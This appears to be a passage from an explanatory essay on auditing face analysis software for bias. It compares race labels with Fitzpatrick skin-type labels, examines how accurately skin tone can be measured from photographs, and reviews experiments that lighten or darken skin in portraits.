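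Gender Shades recorded one feature from the last of these dimensions. A test based on census answers would record a different dimension, and the two could classify this woman differently and both be correct.

How race is measured can change a study's findings. *Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012) found that combining people's own racial identification with how others classify them revealed more complicated patterns of advantage than standard methods do. Race labels can also change in response to the treatment they are supposed to explain. Hanna and colleagues cite surveys by Saperstein and Penner in which people sometimes gave a "darker" racial answer after losing a job or going to prison, and a "lighter" one after their position improved.

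### Phenotype is only part of race

Hanna and colleagues credit Buolamwini and her collaborators with moving tests of image software away from racial categories and towards phenotype. They think this can be a sensible way to define groups when annotators have only pictures. But they warn researchers not to equate race with phenotype, because racial categories and their consequences come from laws, institutions and history.

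Researchers sometimes treat skin tone and race as interchangeable. *Skin Deep* (2023), a review of how computer vision researchers label skin tone, found that they rarely examined the link they assumed between the two. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) used Fitzpatrick skin types as a stand-in for race, "however imperfect", because the researchers thought nobody could reliably determine race from an image. That is true of the race a person identifies with, but it is less of a problem for observed race, since annotators can say what race they take someone to be. The study's test pictures already had labels of this kind.

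Phenotype labels also have an ugly history. Physiognomists claimed to read people's character from their faces, and phrenologists from the shape of their skulls. Both practices supported scientific racism and eugenics. Hanna and colleagues worry that someone could use the facial dimensions and proportions labeled in collections such as IBM's Diversity in Faces to predict a person's psychology.

The worry is realistic. Buolamwini and Gebru mention Faception, an Israeli company whose software purports to detect criminal tendencies and intelligence from a face, and note that governments buy such software. Recording nose shape to count a program's mistakes is very different from judging people by their faces, but other people can reuse the labels. Race labels carry a similar risk because they could help someone build software for racial profiling.

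### Different faces with the same skin tone

As Buolamwini's type IV examples showed, people with the same skin tone can have very different faces. Here is an invented test of a gender classifier on 1,000 lighter-skinned people:

| Lighter-skinned people | Faces | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| East Asian | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

A tester who recorded only skin tone would report a 3% error rate and miss that the program was eleven times as likely to misclassify the East Asian people. Using all six Fitzpatrick types wouldn't reveal the gap if both groups had the same mix of types. Gender Shades couldn't have found such a gap, because the six parliaments it sampled had hardly any East Asian members.

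Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) chose race labels for the 108,501 faces in *FairFace* mainly because skin colour does not separate some racial groups. When they measured skin colour in the pictures, it did not help distinguish East Asian faces from White ones. They also worried about lighting and about changes in a person's skin colour over time.

FairFace has seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Three online workers judged each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted a label if at least two agreed. They then rechecked the labels that differed from a trained model's predictions. The labels therefore record observed race, based on appearance alone. The FairFace label for the woman in Boston might well be Latino, regardless of what she wrote on her census form.

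Racial averages can hide differences too, but race labels can reflect many features of a face at once, while skin tone reflects only one.

### What the law protects

In US employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by colour as well as race. Courts understand colour to mean skin shade or tone, according to *Facts about Race/Color Discrimination*, a page from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the law. An employer can therefore break the law by treating darker-skinned Black workers worse than lighter-skinned ones. This partly answers a common objection to using skin tone, which is that a finding about people with type V skin would be of little use in court because discrimination law protects people because of their race.

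A job requirement that doesn't mention race or colour may also be unlawful if it excludes one racial group, or people of one colour, significantly more than others and isn't important for the job. Suppose an employer uses face recognition to check applicants' identities before an online interview, and the program fails to match 20% of darker-skinned applicants to their own photographs but only 2% of lighter-skinned ones. Those figures would be relevant to a complaint about colour, but they would be only weak evidence of how Black applicants fared as a group, and they could completely hide a problem affecting lighter-skinned East Asian applicants.

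Employers may already have the data for a comparison by race, because the EEOC lets them collect applicants' race on a separate form to track who applies. Few are likely to have applicants' Fitzpatrick skin types on file.

But the agency's guidance also gives some support to phenotype labels. Under the guidance, discrimination based on hair texture or certain facial features is a violation, even if not every member of the race has those traits. Evidence that a program fails people with a particular hair texture could therefore matter legally, although it wouldn't be direct evidence about skin tone.

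### Harm after an error

A system can have the same error rate for two groups and still harm one much more than the other. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans than people of other ethnicities, and more likely to run face recognition searches on them. A false match could link the person stopped to a stranger's criminal record.

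Suppose one search in a thousand produces a false match, regardless of the person's race. If police search 40,000 out of every million Black residents and 10,000 out of every million White residents, the searches will produce 40 false matches for the Black residents and 10 for the White residents. The program is equally accurate for both groups, but Black residents are four times as likely to suffer from its mistakes.

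Error rates alone don't show this difference, whether they are broken down by race or by skin tone. A tester has to combine them with records of whom the police search, and those records usually give race rather than skin tone, if they give either. Results by race are therefore easier to connect with what happens after an error. They may still miss part of the harm, because Monk found that darker-skinned Black Americans were more likely to have been arrested than lighter-skinned ones.

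### The software receives only pixels

Defenders of skin tone labels can reply that a gender classifier receives only an image's pixels, not the race a person reported on a form, so race can affect its errors only through something visible in the picture. Hanna and colleagues largely accept this, writing in a footnote that observed race and phenotype in a sense collapse into one dimension for computer vision, because the software has access only to what is visible.

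Face analysis software may have no concept of race, which is a good argument for studying visible features, but skin tone is only one of them. A photo also shows hair, eyelids, make-up and jewellery, and its quality depends on the camera. Race may be associated with any of these, so testing by race can reveal a problem that testing by skin tone misses.

The reply is also mistaken because knowing what causes an error isn't enough to know who it affects. A rule that firefighters must be at least 180 cm tall depends only on height, but it excludes far more women than men. An employer would have to record applicants' sex as well as their height to discover this. Similarly, if a program failed only on underexposed pictures, a tester would still need race labels to learn whether most of the people in those pictures were Black.

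Buolamwini and Gebru accepted this kind of reasoning for gender. As Hanna and colleagues point out, the audit used phenotype in place of race but did not do the same for gender. Doing so would have meant grouping the parliamentarians by features such as hair length, facial hair and jaw shape. The auditors needed the labels "female" and "male" to mark the products' answers right or wrong, but they also used them to define the groups they compared, because they wanted to know whether the products worked as well for women as for men. They could not have learned this from results for long-haired people with narrow jaws. For the same reason, someone who wants to know whether a product works for Black women needs to know which women are Black.

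### Deriving groups from segregation

Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that a system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequality, while one that uses racial categories helps to preserve them. They propose having a computer find the groups that a society keeps apart, without giving it data on anyone's race.

Their method starts with a list of yes-or-no facts about each person's appearance, social class and national origin. A program adds up the facts for each neighbourhood and uses a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the combination that varies most between neighbourhoods. It then scores each person on that combination and puts everyone above a threshold in one group.

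Here is a simple invented case with two neighbourhoods of equal size:

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Low income | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Born abroad | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The program would give 60 points for darker skin, 40 for low income, and none for birthplace. Darker-skinned people with low incomes would score 100, other darker-skinned people 60, lighter-skinned people with low incomes 40, and everyone else 0. With a threshold of 50, the derived group would include all darker-skinned people and no one else, while a threshold of 30 would add lighter-skinned people with low incomes. The method avoids official racial categories, but somebody still has to choose the facts and the threshold.

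Benthall and Haynes also sketch a version that uses friendships or other social ties instead of neighbourhoods. They had not built or tested either version. They acknowledge that the resulting groups might not match any recognised racial category, but they think a mismatch could reveal a kind of discrimination that nobody had noticed.

Hanna and colleagues agree with much of their diagnosis but not with this remedy. Race has real effects because people believe in it and act on it, so replacing it with "race-like" groups does not address the problem. Groups based on housing segregation may not suit a study of courts or schools. People would probably treat the new groups as races anyway, just as many customers of genetic ancestry companies do with their results despite scientists' warnings.

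The method would also be hard to use in an audit like Gender Shades because it requires data on where people live or whom they know, which portraits don't show.

Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, apply a related idea to skin tone alone, treating it as a continuous measurement and using the data to choose where to divide it. Suppose a program misclassifies 2% of 300 light-skinned people, 2% of 500 medium-toned people and 12% of 200 dark-skinned people. If the tester groups the medium-toned people with the dark-skinned people, the error rates are 2% for the lighter group and 4.9% for the darker group. Grouping them with the light-skinned people instead gives 2% and 12%.

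For two groups, the method chooses the division that maximises π(1 − π)*d*², where π is the share of people in one group and *d* is the gap between the groups. The first division scores about 0.00017 and the second 0.0016, so the method chooses the second. The factor π(1 − π) is larger when the groups are closer in size, which makes the method less likely to single out a few unlucky people.

Choosing groups because they differ tends to exaggerate the gap between them, so a tester should measure the gap again on new faces. Shilova and colleagues report that, for a given model, their findings were stable across two face collections. But even a better dividing line between light and dark skin can't separate White and East Asian people whose skin is equally light.

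### Race as a bundle of sticks

A different problem for social scientists is that they can't assign race at random, the way medical researchers can assign a drug. Some researchers have concluded for this reason that race can't count as a cause at all.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, suggest treating race as a bundle of separate elements and studying one at a time. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015) quotes skin colour, neighbourhood, language and social class as examples.

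Wasow and Sen describe two kinds of study. In one, researchers expose people to a racial cue. They could, for example, send employers identical job applications under different surnames. Surnames can be strong cues. About 90% of Americans called Washington are Black and 98% of those called Yoder are White, according to Wasow and Sen's lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025). The other kind of study compares people within one racial group who differ in one element of race, such as skin tone.

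Skin tone is one of several traits that a race label groups together, and Gender Shades was right to examine it. Researchers can test how it affects software by darkening the skin in a photograph and leaving everything else unchanged, or by comparing lighter- and darker-skinned Black women. But a program that passes a skin tone test could still fail because of hair or facial shape. Because a race label covers all these traits together, comparing results by race can reveal a gap, but not which trait is responsible.

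Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, likes the approach but doubts that it manipulates race itself, arguing that such studies change only the conditions in which people encounter race. Hanna and colleagues report a similar objection, that it makes no sense to imagine two people who are identical except for their race, because race shapes so much of a person's life. A White woman's portrait with darkened skin doesn't show what she would look like if she were Black. This matters less when testing a gender classifier than when testing an employer. The edited portrait is still a fair test of how the program responds to darker skin, though not of how it classifies Black women.

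Whether skin tone or ethnic and racial category matters more can depend on the country. Wasow and Sen describe research in Latin America and the Caribbean that compared the two. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone accounted for more of the economic differences. The categories played a larger role in Guatemala, where many people identify as Indigenous and many others as Mestizo. A tester who recorded only skin tone would therefore miss more in Guatemala than in Haiti.

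### Labelling more of the face

If skin tone is too narrow and race too vague, testers could label several physical features. Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021) did this for face recognition in *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes*. They used 21 categories covering skin type, eyelids, nose shape, lip shape, hair type and hair colour. One annotator labelled 11,654 people in 12 days.

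Researchers then tested how well a program could tell whether two pictures showed the same person. The results are for people with Fitzpatrick skin types III and IV and straight hair. Monolid eyes, which are especially common among East Asian people, have no visible crease in the upper eyelid.

| Other features | Accuracy, monolid eyes | Accuracy, other eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Small lips, narrow nose | 91.7% | 96.5% |
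| Small lips, wide nose | 91.9% | 94.9% |
| Full lips, narrow nose | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| Full lips, wide nose | 91.6% | 95.0% |

In the first row, the program made more than twice as many errors on people with monolid eyes as on the other group, although both groups had the same range of skin types. In the full results, accuracy was lower for monolid eyes in all 11 pairs of groups that differ only in their eyelids. This is real evidence of the gap that the invented table of White and East Asian people illustrated, but for face recognition rather than gender classification.

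The program in that test had learned from a racially unbalanced set of faces. Yucer and colleagues trained another on equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian people. A simple average of its results by skin type is 93.0% for types I to III and 94.2% for types IV to VI, so a tester who compared only lighter and darker people might have seen no problem for darker-skinned people, or anyone else. Its accuracy was 89.7% for people with monolid eyes and 93.8% for everyone else. (The average for lighter skin includes an unusually low score for type I, based on only 602 pairs of pictures.)

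The evidence on other features is less consistent than the researchers suggest. In 7 of the 19 pairs of groups in their table that differ only in nose shape, accuracy was higher for people with wide noses, although the researchers write that it was always lower for them when the other features were the same. Some of these groups are tiny. The group with the lowest accuracy, 78.9%, made up 0.32% of the collection.

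Yucer and colleagues also argue that their labels reveal more bias than race or skin tone labels because accuracy varied more between their groups. That comparison is weak because dividing people into more and smaller groups tends to increase the variation even when a program works equally well for everyone, and because the accuracy figures for racial groups came from another study.

Feature labels don't get rid of race entirely either. The researchers picked features they considered related to race, and chose an annotator with experience of physical differences between races. They hoped to avoid exposing people's race, but anyone who knows a person's skin type, eyelids, lips and hair can often guess it. Hanna and colleagues' warning about physiognomy was about just such detailed labels for noses and lips.

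### Recording race and skin tone together

The simplest alternative is to record both. Suppose a tester runs two gender classifiers on equal numbers of people from four groups, with these invented error rates:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned Black people | 4% | 12% |
| Darker-skinned Black people | 12% | 12% |
| Lighter-skinned South Asian people | 4% | 4% |
| Darker-skinned South Asian people | 12% | 4% |

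A test by race alone would miss the problem in Program A, where the error rate is 8% for both races, and a test by skin tone alone would miss the one in Program B, where it is 8% for both skin tones. A tester with both labels would find the threefold gap in each program and have some idea where to look for the cause.

Researchers in related fields already combine race labels and skin tone. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) took both from photographs, using a program trained on FairFace to label race, human raters to check whether people looked Black, and a separate method to measure skin tone. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) tested image generators against official statistics on who does which job. The researchers needed racial categories for their prompts because the statistics use them, but they judged the resulting pictures by skin tone because they thought nobody could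 reliably infer race from appearance. They warn that matching a racial target doesn't guarantee any particular mix of skin tones.

Recording both race and skin tone has drawbacks. Dividing people by both makes each group smaller, and some combinations are rare. Race is also sensitive information, and a racial label can mislead when there is no record of how it was assigned. Benthall and Haynes recommend noting who assigned each label, when, and in what circumstances. A later tester would then at least know whether the label came from the person, an official or a stranger looking at a photograph.

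Gender Shades could have compared racial groups within South Africa's parliament, which supplied more than half of the benchmark's darker-skinned members. The country's census distinguishes Black African, Coloured, Indian or Asian, and White people. With those labels, Buolamwini and Gebru could have checked whether the products did equally well on that parliament's photographs of, say, Indian and Coloured women with the same skin type. But the parliament supplied only 154 darker-skinned women to divide among the categories, so only a large difference would have been clear.

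## How well can skin tone be measured from a photograph?

Recording skin tone alongside race helps only if the skin tone labels are accurate. An instrument held against the skin can measure its colour well, but testers of face analysis software usually have only photographs. The annotators for Gender Shades rated portraits on the Fitzpatrick scale, which was developed for medical use.

### A scale for sunburn

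The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick created the scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for patients with psoriasis, a skin disease. He designed it for people with "white skin", according to *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI* (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, 2021). Doctors had been choosing doses by hair and eye colour, and some fair-skinned patients had reacted badly. Fitzpatrick therefore added patients' own accounts of how their skin reacted to 45 to 60 minutes of midday sun in a Boston summer, as *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment* (Sommers, Fargo and colleagues, 2019) explains. Type I skin burned easily and peeled, type IV skin didn't burn and had a good tan a week later, and types II and III came in between.

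In 1988 Fitzpatrick published a version with two more types, V for brown skin and VI for black skin. (Sommers and colleagues date the addition to 1986.) *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* (Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd, 2018) points out that types I to IV depend on how skin reacts to sun, while types V and VI depend on its colour or on a person's ethnic origin. Types V and VI therefore measure something close to race. People's answers also change over time, and only two in three chose the same type when researchers repeated the questions a few months later.

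Dermatologists often use the Fitzpatrick scale for purposes other than estimating how skin responds to ultraviolet light. In a survey of 140 dermatologists and trainees reported in *Racial Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type* (2020), 47% said they used it in clinical notes to describe skin colour and 31% to describe race or ethnicity. The researchers recruited some of them at a meeting about skin of colour, so the figures may not be typical of the profession. *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color* (2026) recommends using the scale only to estimate response to ultraviolet light, but acknowledges that dermatologists have no agreed replacement.

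To check the scale against an instrument, Sommers and colleagues asked 446 women in Philadelphia and San Juan, Puerto Rico, to choose a type from short descriptions such as "fair, burns easily". They then measured the skin of each woman's inner upper arm, which gets little sun. The instrument reported L*, or lightness, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white.

| Type chosen | Women | Average L* |
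|---|---|---|
| I | 21 | 68.0 |
| II | 54 | 65.1 |
| III | 143 | 60.3 |
| IV | 54 | 57.3 |
| V | 36 | 51.1 |
| VI | 138 | 42.8 |

The averages fall in the right order. Lightness accounted for about 60% of the variation in the types the women chose, but only 5% among the Black women. One reason is that 71% of the Black women chose type VI, which left little variation to explain. The wording may also have put some of them off. Sommers and colleagues cite a Californian survey of 2,085 Black people in which 59% said none of the descriptions fitted them.

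Buolamwini and Gebru's first reason for avoiding race labels was that Black people have skin of many shades. But when people choose their own skin type, the scale separates Black women from White women much better than it separates Black women from one another, which weakens the case for using skin type instead of race.

The scale also does a poor job of separating type III from type IV, which is where Gender Shades divided lighter skin from darker. Women who chose type III were on average only 3 units lighter than women who chose type IV, and lightness varied a lot within both groups (standard deviations of 8.5 and 10.1). If the readings in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen type IV woman would have lighter skin than a randomly chosen type III woman about 41% of the time.

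### Checking photographs with a colorimeter

Rating skin tone from a photograph differs from asking people about sunburn. The rater sees only how light or dark the skin looks, so the label depends on how accurately the photograph records skin tone.

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, tested how well photographs measure skin tone on 345 volunteers (181 Black, 164 White) at a Maryland laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security. They measured skin colour near each person's left and right cheekbones with a colorimeter, which uses its own fixed light, and averaged the two readings. They also had photographs of the same people, some taken by nine devices on the day of the readings and the rest by various other devices over the previous one to five years. A program found the skin pixels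 in each photograph, averaged their colour and converted the result to L*.

The measured lightness (L*) of the same person's skin could vary widely from one photograph to the next. The range for one person averaged 38 units for Black people and 39 for White people, while the average difference between the two groups was 13 units.

That comparison makes photographs look somewhat worse than they are, because a range depends only on the lightest and darkest of each person's roughly 18 pictures. If the values followed a bell curve, a range of 38 units across 18 pictures would mean a standard deviation of about 10, so roughly two-thirds of the pictures would be within 10 units of that person's average. But 10 units is still most of the gap between the groups, and about a third of the pictures would be off by more than that.

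All of these photographs came from a single location with standard office lighting, so sunshine, flash and coloured bulbs did not cause the variation. Much of it came from differences between cameras. Howard and colleagues also found a smaller range per person in a set of police mug shots, but that set had only two or three pictures of each person, and fewer pictures tend to give a smaller range.

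Better control of the photography brought the pictures much closer to the colorimeter:

| Photographs | Correlation with the colorimeter |
|---|---|
| Many cameras, taken up to five years apart | 0.45 |
| Many cameras, same day, adjusted for each camera's average | 0.78 |
| One camera, corrected using a grey background | 0.92 |

The grey background is the same for everyone, so if it looks too bright in one picture, the program can darken the face by the same amount. With this correction, lightness in a photograph accounted for about 85% of the variation in the colorimeter readings (0.92²), compared with about 20% for the least controlled pictures (0.45²).

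Howard and colleagues also measured how well a lightness cut-off could sort the volunteers into Black and White. With colorimeter readings, a cut-off chosen to give both groups the same error rate misclassified 9.8% of each. The figure was 32.2% with the least controlled photographs and 8% with the corrected ones. Measuring skin tone from the least controlled photographs would therefore have missed much of a real difference between the groups.

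### Sunburn questions against race

The same volunteers answered a one-question survey about their Fitzpatrick type, with options ranging from "Highly sensitive, always burns, never tans" to "Sun insensitive, never burns, deeply pigmented". Their answers explained 48% of the variation in lightness measured by the colorimeter, while a label with only two values, Black or White, explained 72%. Using both raised the figure only to 77%.

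Volunteers' self-reported race predicted how light their skin was better than their self-reported Fitzpatrick type did. Within each racial group, the correlation between type and lightness was a weak 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two measures rank everyone in the same order. Sommers and colleagues had found the same pattern among women in Philadelphia and San Juan.

This sample favored race as a predictor of lightness, though, because the volunteers were all Black or White and their colorimeter readings formed two clusters with little overlap. Race would probably be a worse predictor in a sample that included many South Asian and Latino people, whose skin tones vary widely and overlap with those of both groups.

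Howard and colleagues write of Fitzpatrick types, "Don't use this measure to evaluate computer vision applications". They also argue that studies like Gender Shades never measured Fitzpatrick types, because a doctor assigns a type by questioning or examining a person, and these studies used ratings of photographs.

These two criticisms are somewhat inconsistent. If a rating from a photograph isn't a Fitzpatrick type, the poor results for the sunburn question are weak evidence about the accuracy of such ratings. Someone who judges how dark a face looks might estimate lightness better than someone who asks about tanning. The results for photographs are more relevant but also limited, because the program averaged pixels and had no information about the scene, whereas a person can notice a bright window or a harsh flash and allow for it.

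Human annotators also make mistakes. Howard and colleagues cite research showing that a face's race affects how light or dark people think its skin is. If an annotator judges a man's skin to be darker because he looks Black, his perceived race has influenced a label that was supposed to replace race. Annotators for a test like Gender Shades can't easily avoid this, since they have to look at the whole face.

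### Do raters agree with one another?

In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) had three people independently assign Fitzpatrick types to two sets of mug shots of African-American men from the MORPH collection, nearly 2,000 images in all. All three raters chose the same type for 36% of one set and 31% of the other, and each chose a different type for 4% and 7%, respectively. Two of the three agreed on the rest.

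To improve agreement, the researchers then showed the raters an example face for each skin type, but this didn't help. Some raters tended to give higher numbers than others. Next they used the grey background of the mug shots to correct the colours, which helped a little. After that, any two raters were within one type of each other on at least 89% of the pictures.

Agreement to within one type is less impressive than it sounds. Two raters picking at random among types IV, V and VI would agree to within one type 78% of the time, because only IV and VI are further apart than that. Still, the raters were looking at men of one race, photographed in fairly steady conditions, and it is much easier to tell a dark-skinned Senegalese politician from a pale Finnish one.

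*Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations by Experts* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) compared skin tone ratings from three dermatologists with ratings from online crowds, using 460 pictures of skin conditions. On 320 pictures from textbooks, the dermatologists agreed with the crowds about as well as they agreed with one another. But about 9% of the pictures in a larger collection had already divided the crowd, and on a sample of those, the dermatologists agreed with one another more than with the crowd.

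A dermatologist's training seems to help with unusual cases, such as a disease that has changed the skin's colour, but not much with ordinary ones. Official portraits are mostly ordinary cases. A dermatologist provided the final labels in Gender Shades, but several careful annotators without medical training might have done about as well.

Neither study compared the ratings with instrument measurements, so both measured consistency rather than accuracy. If a picture is too bright, everyone who rates it may agree on a type that is too light. More raters reduce the effect of one person's habits, but they can't remove an error caused by the picture itself.

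### The typology angle

A formula can replace the human rater. The usual one is the individual typology angle, which combines lightness with b*, a measure of colour that runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive):

angle = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

The angle can be shown on a graph with b* along the bottom and L* up the side. It is how steeply a line rises or falls from the point where b* is 0 and L* is 50 to the point for someone's skin. Lighter skin gives a larger angle, and skin with an L* below 50 gives a negative one.

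With a proper instrument, the angle works well. In skin samples that Del Bino and colleagues describe, it accounted for 87% of the variation in melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark. Medical researchers still use it. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of devices that measure blood oxygen, the researchers took four readings from the back of each patient's hand and sorted the patients into the standard categories:

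| Category | Angle |
|---|---|
| Very light | 55° or more |
| Light | 41° to 55° |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° |
| Tan | 10° to 28° |
| Brown | −30° to 10° |
| Dark | below −30° |

Photographs are another matter. Suppose three pictures of one woman differ only in exposure, and her skin has a b* of 18 in all of them:

| L* in the picture | (L* − 50) / b* | Angle | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 15 / 18 | 40° | Intermediate |
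| 55 | 5 / 18 | 16° | Tan |
| 45 | −5 / 18 | −16° | Brown |

Exposure alone has moved her across three categories. Krishnapriya and colleagues match these categories to Fitzpatrick types III, IV and V, so she would count as lighter in the first picture and darker in the other two. This doesn't take an extreme change in lighting. By the standard formula for L*, a drop from 65 to 45 means the camera recorded about 43% as much light, and the 20-unit drop is only about half the range that Howard and colleagues found in one person's photographs. In practice b* would fall as well, to about 14, which would make the last angle about −20° and leave the category unchanged.

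Real collections contain errors of this kind. Krishnapriya and colleagues show seven faces from IBM's Diversity in Faces that an automated method wrongly put in the darkest category. Brightness can cause the opposite error. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) describes a person in a face dataset whom annotators judged to be type VI, although the angle, −15°, was more typical of type V. The researchers suspect that the picture was too bright, in which case the annotators had allowed for lighting that distorted the angle.

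The angle's agreement with human ratings depends heavily on the pictures. On the colour-corrected mug shots, it gave the same type as the three raters' consensus for about 55% of pictures and came within one type for more than 96%. Krishnapriya and colleagues conclude that it agreed with the raters as well as they agreed with one another. But the researchers had chosen new dividing lines between types to suit these pictures, because the usual ones worked poorly, and they didn't test the new lines on other photographs. Groh and colleagues found that the angle agreed with dermatologists significantly less than the dermatologists agreed with one another. Their pictures came from many textbooks and websites and had no shared grey background that could be used to correct the colours.

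*Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) used computer-generated close-ups of skin with known amounts of pigment. Three methods based on the angle identified the right Fitzpatrick type only 27% to 29% of the time, averaged across the types, compared with about 17% for guessing among six. A trained model reached 72%. Some of the angle's errors may come from where the researchers drew the lines between types, because they defined the types by pigment but used standard angle thresholds to predict them. Many of the mistakes were off by only one type.

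### How far to trust the audit's labels

Evidence since 2018 suggests that Buolamwini and Gebru were right to merge the six skin types into two groups, and that comparing two groups is much more reliable than any finer comparison.

The portraits were probably better for measuring skin tone than the least controlled photographs in Maryland and worse than the grey-background ones. Lighting was often similar within a parliament, but each parliament had its own style. The Swedish portraits all had a shadow on the face, which could make a Swedish member look one type darker than an equally pale Finn. But 95.1% of the Swedish members were still classed as lighter, so the shadow can't have moved many of them into the darker group.

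Errors near the line would matter more if they were common, but random ones would make the audit understate the gap. Take IBM's program, which misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 7.1% of lighter-skinned women. Suppose that 10% of the women in each group really belonged in the other, and that the mislabelled women were otherwise typical of their true group. Then the true error rates *d* (darker) and *l* (lighter) would have to satisfy two equations:

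- 0.9*d* + 0.1*l* = 34.7%
- 0.1*d* + 0.9*l* = 7.1%

The true error rates would be about 38% for darker-skinned women and 4% for lighter-skinned women. The true gap would be about 34 points instead of the measured 28, because mixing the two groups makes their error rates look more alike.

Errors in labeling skin tone are more worrying when they depend on the photograph. For example, a test might include 200 women with the same medium skin tone, half of them in underexposed pictures. Suppose a gender classifier misclassifies 40% of the underexposed faces and 5% of the rest. If the annotator labels the women in the dark pictures "darker" and the others "lighter", the test will show error rates of 40% for darker women and 5% for lighter women, although they all have the same skin tone. Underexposure would have caused both the higher error rate and the "darker" labels.

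Mislabeled skin tones can't account for the audit's main result, because the difference in skin tone between most Senegalese and Finnish politicians is real. Krishnapriya and colleagues quote dermatologists who rated published medical photographs and thought that lighting might shift a label by one or two types, but was unlikely to make type V or VI skin look like types I to III. Mislabeling could be a more serious problem among the South African politicians, whose skin tones were the most mixed. But their portraits had consistent lighting, and Howard and colleagues' results suggest that consistent photography makes skin tone labels reliable. A few wrong labels would also be unlikely to explain why all of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

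The separate results for the six types are much less reliable. All three raters agreed on only about a third of the mug shots of Black men, so a type V group in a test like this one will probably include many people whom another rater would call type IV or VI. This would hide some of the difference between neighbouring types, and a tester might wrongly conclude that a program works equally well for all Black people.

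One of the main reasons for using skin type was to compare shades within a racial group. To do this reliably, a tester would need a colorimeter or carefully controlled photographs, which means bringing people into a laboratory instead of collecting their portraits from the web. Howard and colleagues did this with 345 people, about a quarter as many as in Buolamwini and Gebru's benchmark.

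## Does darker skin itself cause the errors?

Gender Shades alone can't show whether darker skin itself causes the errors, because skin type in its benchmark is closely tied to continent. By Buolamwini and Gebru's figures, about 570 of the 589 darker-skinned parliamentarians sat in African parliaments, and about 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned ones sat in European parliaments. The two groups therefore also differed in ancestry, and probably in hairstyle, make-up and dress. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that "darker skin alone may not be fully responsible for misclassification". Their South African check couldn't rule out ancestry, hairstyle or dress as causes, since members of one parliament can differ in these ways too.

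Suppose skin tone has no effect on a gender classifier's output, but the classifier mistakes 40% of women with short hair and 5% of women with long hair for men. If 80% of the darker-skinned women in a test have short hair, compared with 20% of the lighter-skinned women, the error rates will be 33% for darker-skinned women and 12% for lighter-skinned women. The rate is nearly three times as high for darker-skinned women, even though the classifier would make the same mistakes if their skin were lighter.

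People often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Skin tone marks whom the software fails.** Gender Shades is direct evidence for this, at least among members of parliament. It remains true even if something else causes the errors.
- **Skin tone causes the failure.** To test this, researchers have to change skin tone while leaving everything else in the picture alone.
- **The training pictures lacked such faces.** To test this, researchers have to examine the training pictures, or train the same program on different ones and compare the results.

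### Lightening and darkening the portraits

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, changed the skin tone in real portraits. They worked at IBM Research, and IBM was one of the three companies in the audit. The benchmark's terms of use kept them from working with it directly, so they collected portraits from the same six parliaments and labelled the skin tones themselves. This gave them 1,204 faces, including 212 darker-skinned women.

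They used the version of IBM's gender classifier available in August 2018, after the company had updated it. It misclassified 17.5% of the darker-skinned women, 1.5% of the lighter-skinned women and under 1% of the men in either group. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17.0% on darker-skinned women in their re-test that month, so the near-copy seems to be a good substitute for the original.

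A computer can store each pixel of a colour picture as one number for brightness and two for colour. Muthukumar and colleagues found that the two colour numbers for skin were much the same for everyone in the portraits, and that nearly all the variation in skin tone was in brightness. So they could make someone's skin look lighter or darker by changing only the brightness, which they did in two ways.

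In the simpler method, the team found the most common brightness among the skin pixels and shifted it to a target value, adding 60, for example, to move it from 90 to 150. This was quick, but the pictures often looked unnatural. The other method, optimal transport, gave the skin the same spread of brightness values as another person's skin while changing the picture as little as possible. The results looked more realistic, but each took up to a minute to compute, so the team used only ten target skin tones.

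IBM's program gives each face a score from 0 to 1 and labels it male if the score is above 0.5. The team compared each woman's original score with her average score across the altered versions.

| | Simple shift | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women (of 212) classified correctly only after lightening | 5 | 9 |
| Lighter-skinned women (of 296) misclassified only after darkening | 0 | 2 |

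If darker skin fully explained the gap between the two groups of women, darkening the lighter-skinned women's skin in the photos should have made the program misclassify about 47 more of them. Lightening the darker-skinned women's skin would have lowered their error rate from 17.5% to about 15% or 13%, still far above the lighter-skinned women's 1.5%. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

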